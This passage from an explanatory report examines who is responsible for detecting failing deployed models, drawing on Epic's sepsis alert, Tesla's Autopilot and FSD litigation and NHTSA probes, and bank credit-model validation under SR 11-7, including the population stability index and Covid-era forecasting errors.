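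None of the checks for change over time would have revealed that the model was already weak at Michigan in 2018, because its performance there had not dropped. Finding the weakness required testing the model against outcomes from the hospital's own patients. Comparing inputs with the 2013–2015 training data might have shown that Michigan's patients were different, but only Epic and the three original health systems had those data.

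Slow deterioration is also hard for staff to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied it to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, of whom about 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. Nurses would probably not notice a change of that size spread over nine years.

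### What federal rules require

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, which leaves out much of the AI that hospitals use. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes from that definition some software that supports a clinician's decision, provided the clinician can independently review the reasons for its recommendation. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alert as an example of a device. By then, Epic had been supplying its model to hospitals for four years without FDA clearance. The agency revised this guidance in January 2026 and eased its approach to some decision-support software.

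Even when the FDA regulates software, a review before sale cannot show how the product will work at each hospital that buys it. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the US, Britain and the EU all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. He warns that a decline in performance can go unnoticed for months. The FDA is still considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026).

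Other federal rules cover what hospitals can learn about a model. The American Medical Association's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* summarises them. A rule finalised in December 2023 requires developers of federally certified record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including a description of the training data and how the developer tested the tool. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider deregulation.

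Such a description helps a buyer ask better questions. For example, a children's hospital could see that a model was trained only on data from adults. But the rule did not require developers to supply the records or detailed summaries needed for a two-sample test.

A 2024 federal anti-discrimination rule requires hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use characteristics such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It does not require them to test whether a model is accurate for their patients in general.

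### What the contract leaves to the buyer

Where the rules don't specify who must monitor the model or who pays if it harms someone, the contract between vendor and hospital largely determines both. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises health-care buyers to negotiate for monitoring information and support, and for indemnification, which is a promise that the developer will cover certain legal claims. It also recommends that buyers require the developer to carry enough insurance and make sure that disclaimers in the terms of use do not apply.

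The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* that vendors may resist broad indemnification, especially when they use a customer's data to improve models for other clients. A large hospital system can refuse to sign, but a small hospital that already keeps all its records in one company's software has much less bargaining power.

Contract terms can also affect claims by patients. Bettelheim describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are beginning to hold AI companies responsible for how their systems behave.

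An injured patient may struggle to establish who was at fault. The law professor Glenn Cohen, quoted in Medical Brief, warns that the parties may blame one another and may already have shifted liability between themselves by contract. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) uses the Epic model as one example of an "accountability vacuum", in which the law applies but nobody has clearly assigned the work of validating, monitoring and correcting a system.

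### Which hospitals test their models

The best national figures come from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, which Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*. They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their record software. Among hospitals that used models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

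Hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Independent hospitals with little money were less likely to test a model, although they may depend more on a vendor's product. The survey relies on self-reports, and a hospital could answer yes after a single test before launch, so the share that would notice a later decline in performance is probably below 61%.

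A small hospital that is willing to test the alert may still have too few sepsis cases to judge its performance. Suppose it has 2,000 admissions a year and 70 cases of sepsis. If it measures an AUROC of 0.70 on a full year of data, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.77. That interval is consistent with both the poor result at Michigan and the bottom of the range that Epic reported. To get a clearer answer, the hospital would have to wait several years or combine its data with data from similar hospitals.

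### Who should do the monitoring

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among doctors, developers and health-care organisations. In it, the AMA argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they do not control much of how the tools are built and used, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA also criticises the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

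In November, the AMA called for laws to put this into practice. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants to protect doctors from liability when a product injures a patient despite being used as intended. Developers would have to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors.

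These proposals would benefit the AMA's own members, but its point about control is sound. A doctor who sees a high sepsis score may have no way to tell that the model used incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. A doctor who treats only a few sepsis patients a month can't judge whether the alerts have become less accurate overall.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, arguing that many systems are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard to find. The Michigan studies weaken this argument, since the researchers found the model's poor accuracy by comparing its scores with patient records, and the nurses noticed the extra alerts without knowing how the model worked. The argument is stronger for repairs, because Michigan could pause the first version or change its threshold, but only Epic could change the weights.

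Device makers want to avoid a general monitoring duty. Their trade group, AdvaMed, has urged the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and not to require monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. In its reply to the Michigan study, Epic similarly assigned the work of tuning to the hospital. Vendors can't see every local change; Epic could not have known, for example, which operations Michigan was about to cancel. But a vendor with hundreds of customers is much better placed than a small hospital to find out that a model performs poorly at many sites, if the customers share their results.

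An outside organisation could also combine results from many hospitals. ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on patient safety, has received an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, announced this on November 18 and is looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable. ECRI has also begun receiving reports about AI through its existing network for reporting problems with medical devices.

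Schabacker advises hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take it offline. He argues that requiring a clinician to review each output is not enough unless the hospital also checks how often reviewers catch serious errors. Someone must also decide when a suspended system is safe to use again. For a sepsis model, that would mean testing it on the hospital's current patients with the alerts hidden from staff, so that the alerts do not influence the treatment later counted as evidence of sepsis.

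## Driver assistance in glare and fog: carmaker and driver

A driver may have only seconds to notice that the road or the weather no longer suits the software steering the car, far less than the weeks that nurses in Michigan had to notice that the sepsis alerts had changed. Carmakers have mostly left this check to drivers, and two American cases, both about Tesla, show the problems with that. In the first, a driver was able to use Tesla's Autopilot on a road it was not designed for. In the second, the software was supposed to warn drivers when the cameras' view was no longer clear enough. According to the US road safety regulator, it gave no warning or gave one too late in nine crashes.

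### Who has to notice at each level of automation

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its maker designed it for. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) quotes a definition that covers "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" as well as features of the road. One system might be designed for divided highways in clear weather, and another for the streets of a single city at under 35 mph.

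The engineering association SAE International divides automation into six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, and at Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. From Level 2 up the car controls both, and these levels differ in who has to notice a problem.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who must notice that the car is leaving its domain | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
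| 2 | Driver | Driver | The driver takes over |
| 3 | System | System | The system asks the driver to take over, with enough warning |
| 4 | System | System | The system brings the car to a safe stop if nobody takes over |
| 5 | System | Nobody, because the domain has no such limits | Not applicable |

A Level 2 system can therefore steer, brake and accelerate without being able to detect when conditions exceed its limits. Both Tesla systems discussed here, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), are Level 2. But SAE's levels only describe how a system and a driver share the work. A carmaker can still add its own check at Level 2, and whether the law requires one is a separate question.

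### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, on Card Sound Road in a 2019 Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. The road has two undivided lanes and is mostly unlit, and pedestrians and stopped cars are common. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, with a limit of 45 mph on roads that weren't highways. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and drove at 62 mph.

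The driver dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash. At 62 mph a car travels about 150 feet in that time, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has only 0.15 seconds left to brake. McGee accepted that, if he had been looking, he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds before reaching it.

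A detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably not have helped, because the car recognised what was in front of it. The road did not match the conditions Tesla had stated. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads" and required a fully attentive driver, but Tesla let drivers activate it on two-lane county roads.

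Tesla could apparently have checked the type of road with little new technology. The 45 mph limit applied only off the highway, so the software must already have distinguished highways from other roads. Tesla used that information to limit the car's speed but not to make Autopilot unavailable.

### Should Tesla have restricted Autopilot?

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. According to the law firm WSHB, the court dismissed their claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation before trial, but let a jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes two main theories of defective design: that Autopilot could be used on roads it was not designed for, and that it did too little to make sure drivers paid attention.

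The two tests for a defective design under Florida law are whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. On the second test, the plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, pointed to evidence that at least two other manufacturers had limited their driver-assistance systems by 2019. Another expert, Mary Cummings, testified that GM and Ford did not let their systems operate outside the conditions those systems could handle.

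Strong evidence also supported the theory about attention. Autopilot measured force on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was attentive. After repeated warnings it recorded a "strikeout" and switched off for the rest of the drive, but a driver could reset it by shifting into park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, and he restarted Autopilot an average of 2.5 minutes later. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from a second.

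Moore argued that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, because a different rule would have changed the timing of earlier strikeouts, and nobody could know whether McGee would have been suspended that day. The court called Tesla's point persuasive but left it to the jury. It also noted that Tesla had since introduced a seven-day suspension.

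The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, had recommended both kinds of safeguard before McGee bought his car. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, it advised six carmakers, including Tesla, to limit driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and Tesla did not respond to these. Tesla later argued that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, had rejected the recommendations.

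NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls did not sufficiently ensure that drivers paid attention, while the system's ease of use and degree of control encouraged drivers to trust it. The agency also called the name "Autopilot" misleading. Tesla responded with a recall but did not restrict the system to suitable roads. NHTSA then noted 20 crashes since the recall and opened another investigation into whether it was adequate.

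### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Insurance Journal reports that this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, and that Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, according to Electrek.

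The result depended partly on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver found 67% at fault, as this one was, would have recovered nothing from Tesla, so lawsuits by injured drivers give carmakers only a weak reason to restrict a system.

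Tesla argues that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". It also relies on SAE's guidance, under which the driver of a Level 2 car decides when using the system is appropriate. The plaintiffs answered that, under the same guidance, only Level 5 systems can operate without a limited domain. Both readings are correct, but neither decides the case, because rules for drivers don't determine what a carmaker should do about drivers who foreseeably break them.

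Tesla's best argument is that Autopilot did not cause the crash. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that making Autopilot unavailable would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. About a minute before the crash, the car also displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. But a driver who has to steer can't look away for long without leaving the lane, and the court thought it reasonable to infer that McGee was more distracted because Autopilot was steering.

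The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade associations support Tesla and object to the verdict more broadly. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they argue that restricting where a system can operate was not industry custom in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected it. They say the plaintiffs faulted the car for lacking extra features only because it already had one useful feature, Autopilot. They argue that under the plaintiffs' reasoning, a company could reduce its liability by offering no driver assistance at all, and drivers would lose technology that saves lives.

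The Chamber's concern about innovation is reasonable, but its argument proves less than it suggests. A power saw needs a guard that a hammer doesn't, because the saw creates the danger that the guard reduces. Likewise, a restriction on where Autopilot can run only makes sense in a car that has Autopilot. The objection is stronger against another of the plaintiffs' proposals, automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane, which the Chamber warns could make cars brake for nonexistent hazards and cause rear-end collisions. Preventing drivers from turning on Autosteer on unsuitable roads does not carry that risk.

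The punitive damages are more vulnerable on appeal. Florida generally limits them to three times the compensatory damages. The trial court applied the limit to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The Chamber says the court should have applied it only to Tesla's share, which would allow about $128 million. It also cites a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages against Tesla on what the Chamber calls nearly identical facts. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) likewise argues that nothing Tesla did was bad enough to justify punishment. If the appeals court removed only the punitive award, Tesla would still owe $42.6 million for a design the jury found defective.

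### Software that checks what the cameras can see

Visibility is harder to classify than road type because it can change within seconds, and a driver may not be able to tell how much it affects the car. Thick fog is obvious to anyone, but a driver wearing sunglasses may see the road well while glare from low sun obscures a camera's view. A rule that the driver must notice when the system reaches its limits is much harder to follow when those limits depend on the camera's view.

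Tesla once used radar as well as cameras. Elon Musk said in about 2015, in a statement the U.S. District Court quotes, that the radar could "see through fog, rain, snow, and dust". In mid-2021, Tesla began moving to cameras alone. It also introduced "degradation detection", software meant to detect when poor visibility is impairing the system and alert the driver.

Like the image-quality filter in the Thai eye clinics, this software checks individual inputs for known faults such as glare. But a car can't pause while someone cleans the lens or waits for the sun to move, so detecting a fault helps only if it happens early enough for the driver to act.

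Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced system, works on city streets as well as highways. NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of it (PE24031) in October 2024, after carmakers' mandatory crash reports showed four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed that evaluation in March, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

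The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. This implies that it would probably have made no difference to the other six. When NHTSA closed the evaluation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

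Nine crashes are also too few to show how often the software fails, and the real number may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes in which FSD was on, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. The number of trips through fog or glare that ended safely is unknown, so nobody can say whether FSD crashes more often in these conditions than an ordinary driver would.

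That comparison would not fully answer NHTSA's concern, because the alleged defect is that the software fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. FSD could be safer than the average driver overall and still have a warning system that misses most dangerous cases. To measure this, someone would have to review a sample of drives in fog and glare and count how often the cameras were impaired without an alert. Only Tesla has the recordings to do that for its whole fleet.

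In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars and includes six more recent incidents that may be related. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* explains that the agency must complete this step before it can pursue a recall.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla

In request 7 of *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter of July 2, 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla to list the visibility conditions in which FSD stays on, those in which it hands control back to the driver, and those it cannot recognise. The last list is the most important for safety because the system can warn the driver about a condition it recognises, but the driver has to notice the others without help.

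Tesla can compile such a list only for conditions it has tested or seen in crashes. In another request, which would help it judge how thorough the testing was, NHTSA asks for the size of the datasets used to train and test the detection software, and how many examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks for the alarm threshold and counts of correct detections, false alarms and missed detections. If Tesla had tested the software on thousands of examples of glare but only a few of dust, NHTSA could learn little from its overall accuracy about how it performs in a dust storm.

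NHTSA also wants to know how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it first comes into view, then to alert the driver, and finally to switch off. These times matter because a car at 65 mph travels 95 feet a second. By a rough calculation, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 345 feet to stop. If the system takes two seconds to recognise dense fog and another second to alert the driver, the car travels a further 286 feet, for a total of about 630 feet. A driver who has looked away or is on a wet road needs more.

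In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks what evidence supported the change and how it affected drivers' ability to respond. Too many loud warnings may annoy drivers and lead them to ignore the system, as engineers ignore monitors that raise too many alarms. But a silent yellow message is easy to miss, especially for someone who has come to trust the car. In a separate request, NHTSA asks about changes that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards.

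Several of NHTSA's questions concern Tesla's decision to rely on cameras. The agency asks for background on an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It also asks for test results for "direct photon-counting", a way of processing camera data that Tesla said in April 2025 had eliminated the glare problem. Even if this method works against glare, it may do little for fog or dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the camera.

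### What drivers are told

Drivers can supervise FSD better when they know its limits. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 examples of other public messages and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

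These messages make it unclear which conditions Tesla says the system is meant for. Autopilot's manual named suitable roads, but the software did not restrict use to them. With FSD, a driver who believes Musk's statement has no reason to switch the system off in fog, while Tesla can still point to the footnote and say that the driver was responsible. NHTSA asks Tesla for any research on how well customers understand what FSD can do in poor visibility. In a German survey that Tesla had commissioned on Autopilot, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. The same share across 3.2 million cars would be more than 200,000 drivers.

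In a letter sent during the earlier evaluation, NHTSA also objected to a function that could encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. A Level 2 system relies on the driver to notice its mistakes, so such a function would recommend FSD to the people least able to supervise it, even though they may well benefit from help with steering.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those about the "Radar Saves Us" document, the nine crashes and the design of driver alerts. The deadline for request 7, on the conditions the system cannot recognise, stayed in August. If Tesla failed to answer fully, it could face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

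### When nobody in the car can take over

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), these cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a passenger who notices fog closing in can't take over the driving. The operator has to make sure the system detects when conditions exceed its limits and stops safely, even if the passenger is asleep.

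Stopping safely is harder than switching the system off, because a car that halts in its lane in dense fog may be hit from behind. The car needs to find a shoulder or a side street while it can still detect one, so the detection threshold has to leave enough visibility for that manoeuvre. An operator can also act before a trip begins, by refusing bookings when the forecast is bad or recalling every car in one part of the city. Private owners decide only for their own cars, usually with much less information about what the cameras can handle.

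In Austin, Tesla is both the carmaker and the operator. If a Cybercab hit a parked car in fog, a jury might still blame another road user or a supplier, but there would be no driver to bear 67% of the fault, as McGee did. NHTSA opened an audit on the day the service started, mainly to examine how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal safety standards, including whether it did so on the basis that some standards don't apply to a car without manual controls.

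## Credit models in US banks: the user of the model checks

US bank regulators, like carmakers, leave most of the checking to the user of the model. But a bank is much better placed to do it than a driver. It has staff who can test a model and records of which borrowers repaid, and it loses money when borrowers default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It asked banks to validate every model they used, including those they bought. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with a shorter and looser document, SR 26-2.

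### The population stability index

A credit scorecard turns facts about an applicant, such as income and number of credit cards, into a score, which the bank uses to estimate the probability of default. Default usually means missing three payments within 12 months (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, 2023), so a bank has to wait about a year to compare predictions with outcomes. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) put the wait at up to 18 to 24 months. In the meantime, banks compare the scores of current applicants with those of the people whose data was used to build the scorecard.

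The customary measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides the scores into bands and compares the old share of applicants in each band, pᵢ, with the new share, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ), summing over the bands i

Suppose each of four bands held 25% of applicants when the developer built the model, and the shares are now 15%, 20%, 25% and 40%.

| Score band | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new/old) | Contribution |
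|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest | 25% | 40% | +0.15 | +0.470 | 0.071 |
| Total | | | | | 0.133 |

By custom, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the bank should rebuild the model. The bank in the table would therefore investigate. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to an example published in 1994 by Lewis, who wrote about credit scoring.

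The PSI measures the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose the default rates in the four bands, from the lowest scores to the highest, are 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%. The change in the table then lowers the expected default rate from 3.75% to 2.9%. If the new shares were reversed, with 40% of applicants in the lowest band, the expected rate would rise to 4.75%, but the PSI would still be 0.133.

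### Why 0.1 and 0.25 have no fixed meaning

Two samples from the same population rarely have exactly the same shares, so the PSI is usually above zero even when nothing has changed. With B bands, m old applicants and n new ones, its average in that case is approximately:

(B − 1) × (1/m + 1/n)

With four bands and two samples of 100, this gives 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. Chance alone would push the index above 0.1 about 17% of the time, and to 0.133 or higher about 8% of the time. With 10,000 applicants in each sample, the average is 0.0006, and a PSI of 0.133 would be overwhelming evidence of a change. The same PSI can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on the number of applicants and bands. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that the customary thresholds do not account for the rates of false alarms and missed detections.

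Potgieter and colleagues used simulation to measure how often the index gives false alarms and how often it misses real changes, treating the old shares as exactly known. With 50 borrowers, ten bands and no real change, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of trials. With 500 borrowers and a real change, it reached 0.25 in at most 0.03% of trials. The second result counts less against the index, because the change they chose had a true index of 0.1, which an accurate measurement should put below 0.25. The false alarms are a more serious problem, since some banks have portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers.

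They suggest that a bank decide how large a change in any band's share it can tolerate, such as five percentage points, and then test whether the data show a larger change. This gives the threshold a practical meaning and accounts for sample size. But the tolerance still applies to the mix of borrowers, not to the model's error.

### What the index misses

A high PSI doesn't show what caused the shift. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit record for advertising, everybody gains an enquiry and the scores fall, although nobody has become less likely to repay.

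A low PSI can also be misleading. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested the index and related monitors on 1.37 million loans from the online lender Lending Club. Artificial changes to the inputs raised the PSI by as much as 1.84. When Solozobov changed only the relation between inputs and defaults, every monitor's reading stayed exactly the same, as it would for any check that doesn't use outcomes.

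The OCC's 1997 bulletin therefore asked for two sets of reports. "Front-end" reports, such as the PSI, compare new applicants with those the model was built on. "Back-end" reports compare predictions with repayments once the loans have aged. In the OCC's example, a score of 200 once meant 60 good accounts for every bad one but now means 30. If the odds halve at every score, the model still ranks borrowers as well as before, and developers often call such a model valid. Accurate ranking may be enough for a bank that only wants to pick its best applicants, but a bank that uses the scores to set interest rates would expect about 1.6% of accounts scoring 200 to go bad, when the true figure is 3.2%.

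Even the back-end reports cover only people who got a loan. The bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it is more likely to notice when a model has become too lenient than when it has become too strict.

### Who checks the model inside the bank

SR 11-7 divided the work among several groups. Developers built the model, tested it and documented its limits. The business unit that used it, such as the credit card division, was the "model owner" and was responsible for its use and performance. Validators, who had no stake in the result, examined the design and checked the model against outcomes, initially and then at regular intervals. Control staff could restrict a model's use. Internal audit checked whether validation had happened on time and whether everyone had followed the bank's policies, but did not repeat the validation. The board of directors had ultimate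 responsibility.

The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted models to face "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. The regulators wrote that this requires incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on lending volume has little incentive to criticise a model that approves more loans. Even a skilled, independent validator is ineffective if managers can ignore the findings.

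Users also notice problems, but the regulators warned that users are less likely to question results that benefit them. The nurses in Michigan complained about the sepsis model because it gave them extra work. A credit card division that meets its sales targets because a model approves too many people has little reason to complain until borrowers start to default.

Loan officers sometimes override a model's recommendation, and SR 11-7 asked banks to track how those loans turned out. If officers override the model often, or their decisions consistently turn out better than the model's, it probably needs revision.

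### A vendor's model that the bank cannot inspect

Many banks buy scores or whole models from companies that keep the details secret. Under SR 11-7, the bank still had to validate its own use of the product, and the regulators described ways to do this without seeing the code.

Before buying a model, the bank should get the vendor's test results, a statement of the model's limits and information about the development data, and judge whether those data represent its own customers. It can then run a sensitivity analysis, changing one input to see how the output changes. If an applicant's score rises when the bank increases only the number of missed payments, something is probably wrong. The bank can also benchmark the model by scoring the same applicants with a different one, although two models that agree may share a fault. Finally, it should compare the vendor's predictions with its own customers'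 repayments, and have a plan in case the vendor withdraws the product.

In 1997, OCC examiners reported that some banks were using scoring models on products, groups of applicants or regions that the models had not been built or tested for. The OCC accepted this as a temporary measure in a new market, but only if the bank first considered how similar the new customers were to those the model was built for, and tested the model soon afterwards, for example within three months.

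Google, which has a commercial interest, argues that banks don't need a vendor's code to validate a model and that forcing disclosure would deter companies from supplying good ones. The Michigan tests of Epic's sepsis model, which relied on scores and patient records, support the first claim. But a bank does need some information about the development data. To calculate a population stability index (PSI), it needs only the share of the development sample in each score band, which a vendor can supply without revealing its code or any customer's record.

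One bank's checks also can't address the risk of many banks relying on the same model. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) warn in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* that this could lead banks to make similar decisions and, in the worst case, threaten the financial system.

### How the checks fared in 2020

In spring 2020, US unemployment rose to 14.8%. In earlier recessions, many people who lost their jobs had stopped paying their debts, and banks had fitted their models to this pattern. This time, delinquencies on mortgages and car loans fell (Federal Reserve, 2021). Credit card delinquencies fell too, and Becnel (2021), in *Credit Card Delinquencies Decline and Defaults Remain Resistant to the Pandemic*, points to government relief and forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers pause payments.

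As a result, the models that banks use to forecast losses were badly wrong. Sengupta and Wheeler (2024), in *Credit card loss forecasting*, report large errors at many US banks in 2020. *Strange new world of Covid economics upends loan-loss models* reports that the world's largest banks set aside $252.1 billion for bad loans in the second quarter of 2020 and later revised the figure down. *From one extreme to another* describes the opposite error in 2021, when the same kind of model produced forecasts that lenders considered too low.

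Training on a past crisis would not have prevented the models' errors in 2020. *Forecasting Credit Card Portfolio Losses in the Great Recession* found that models fitted to data without a serious downturn could severely underestimate losses in one. If a bank had corrected that fault by adding data from 2008, its model would have predicted mass default from mass unemployment, but the job losses of 2020 did not lead to mass default.

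The PSI would also have been a poor guide, because the scores had become less reliable. Lenders reported borrowers in forbearance as if they were still paying. Surane's *Fed: Almighty credit score isn't as reliable POST-COVID* reports that credit scores rose by an average of 14 points for homeowners who paused their mortgage payments, compared with 7 points for other borrowers. A bank that tracked its customers' scores would have seen them move towards the safer bands, as in the table above, during a historic rise in unemployment.

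Comparing predictions with outcomes was also harder than usual. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) notes that forbearance changed how lenders recorded distress, so being 90 days late no longer meant quite the same thing. A validator who looked only at the recorded default rates in the paper's data would have found no sign of a crisis, since they were 0.83% to 0.89% for the loans used to develop the model, 0.68% for loans made in 2020 and 1.00% for those made in 2021.

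Credit card delinquencies began to rise at the end of 2021. The St. Louis Fed's *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency* (2023) found high delinquency among people whose scores had improved during the pandemic, and a wider gap than in the past between them and the comparison group. The essay calls this only "suggestive evidence" that these borrowers differed from people who had improved their scores in normal times. If they did, this was a concept shift, because the same score now went with a higher risk of default.

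The most useful information in 2020 was that governments and lenders had changed the rules, which staff knew but the models didn't include. The OCC had recommended in 1997 that banks keep a log of events that might affect a model, but noted that many didn't. *Adjusting loss forecasts for the impacts of government assistance and loan forbearance* proposes treating the models' forecasts as an upper limit, showing what losses might have been without help, and subtracting the estimated effect of the help. Such adjustments depend heavily on judgement, which is a good reason for the independent review that SR 11-7 required.

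The best survey evidence comes from Britain. Bholat and colleagues report that about 35% of banks in an August 2020 survey said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits* gives the sample as 32 banks, so about 11 reported harm. The results don't show how large the decline was or which check detected it. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* concludes that banks need more continuous monitoring because occasional tests cannot keep up with such changes.

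### What the regulators changed in 2026

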